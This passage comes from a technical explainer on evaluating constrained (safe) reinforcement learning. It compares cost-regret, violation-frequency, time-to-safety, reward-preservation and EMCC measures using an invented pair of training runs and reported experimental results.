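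The checkpoints should be unevenly spaced. If the cost rises and falls once every 20 updates and the program also saves a checkpoint every 20 updates, every checkpoint captures the same point in the cycle and the run looks steady. Testing all checkpoints on the same layouts makes differences between them easier to see, because a hard layout raises the cost of each. But an unlucky set of layouts then shifts every result in the same direction.

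Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, recommend reporting separate figures for variation over time within a run, between runs, and between episodes of a fixed policy. For each, they measure the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles and the average of the worst results. Within a run, they apply these measures to the changes from one evaluation to the next, so that steady improvement adds less to the measured instability. They also measure how far performance drops below its earlier peak, which detects a slow decline made of many small steps. They designed these measures for reward, so for cost the worst results are the highest values. In their tests of standard algorithms without cost limits, the algorithm with the best median performance was not always the most reliable.

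### Two runs with the same mean cost

Several measures describe instability during training more directly, but they can disagree. Consider the last 12 epochs of two invented training runs with a limit of 25:

| Epochs | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–9 | 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady run, mean cost | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Swinging run, mean cost | 42 | 12 | 42 | 12 |

Suppose also that in the steady run the robot drives straight through one hazard in each episode, so its 27 hazard steps are consecutive. In the swinging run it only clips the edges of hazards, for three steps at a time. Both runs average 27, so their cost rates are the same, but the other measures separate them:

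| Measure | Steady run | Swinging run |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cost regret | 24 | 102 |
| Violation frequency | 1 | 0.5 |
| Time to safety | Never recovers | 3 epochs |
| Maximum consecutive cost steps, as a share of the episode | 0.027 | 0.003 |

Strong cost regret adds up only the excess over the limit:

$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

The steady run is 2 over the limit in each of 12 epochs, and the swinging run is 17 over in each of six. Weak regret, which lets a low cost cancel a high one, would be 24 for both. Müller and colleagues defend the strong version with the example of a vehicle that hits a wall, since driving cautiously in the next episode does not make up for the crash. Ray and colleagues argue instead that equal total costs usually mean equal amounts of danger, so a measure should count every cost, including those below the limit. The two positions suit different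 uses of a limit, because a crash is bad whatever the average, whereas gradual wear on a machine adds up.

Strong regret does not show when the violations happened or how they were distributed. One epoch at 125 adds as much as ten epochs at 35. A run that starts far over the limit and then settles for good can have a higher regret than one that is still oscillating at the end.

Violation frequency and time to safety, both from *CSPO*, don't measure the size of a violation. The steady run has the worst possible violation frequency even though it is only 8% over the limit. Time to safety is also undefined for a run that never recovers, so an average over completed recoveries would leave that run out.

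*CSPO* also measures reward preservation, which is how much reward a policy keeps while it returns to the limit. The swinging robot recovers quickly, but if its reward halves each time its cost falls to 12, its reward preservation is poor. A robot that has learned nothing has no reward to lose, so a good value means little unless the reward is also reported. On three speed-limit tasks, the CSPO algorithm's values were between 0.99 and 1.04, which means it lost almost no reward. It took longer to recover where the cost changed steeply with the policy's parameters. On Humanoid, recovery took 6.2 epochs in steep regions and 2.3 in flat ones.

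Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), the measure that Eckel and colleagues introduced, looks inside the episodes:

$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\Big],$$

where $D$ is a batch of episodes, $m_\tau$ is the longest unbroken series of cost steps in episode $\tau$, and $l_\tau$ is the episode's length. Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for each third of training and keep only the worst 10% of batches. It ranks the invented runs in the opposite order to strong regret, because the steady robot stays inside a hazard for longer.

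A policy with a low EMCC can still be unsafe. In a simple task with a forbidden circular region, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to cross the region by a short route. Its EMCC was low late in training, yet its final cost was about 9, above the limit of 5. On the hardest version of the task, CPO and an off-policy method with a tail limit had the same cost rate, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and the other method's was 0.50. By this measure CPO trained more safely, yet its finished policies had a mean cost of 8.3, while those of the other method had almost no cost. EMCC also uses the worst episode in each batch, so it tends to be higher for algorithms with larger batches. In these experiments CPO collected at least ten episodes per batch and the off-policy methods only one.

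### Noise in the measures themselves

Any measure based on an epoch's mean cost can indicate instability where there is none. The experiments in *CSPO* used 20,000 steps per epoch, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, an epoch's mean cost has a standard error of 6.7. A policy that never changes and has a true cost of exactly 25 would then have an average time to safety of two epochs, even though it has nothing to recover from. The CSPO algorithm's shortest average recovery times are close to two epochs.

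Strong regret grows in the same way, because only errors above the limit count towards it. A policy fixed exactly at the limit would accumulate about 2.7 per epoch, or more than 1,300 over 500 epochs.

Retesting saved checkpoints for 1,000 episodes each can show which violations were real. A policy with a true cost of 22 would appear to exceed the limit in about a third of 20-episode epochs, but in fewer than 0.1% of 1,000-episode tests.
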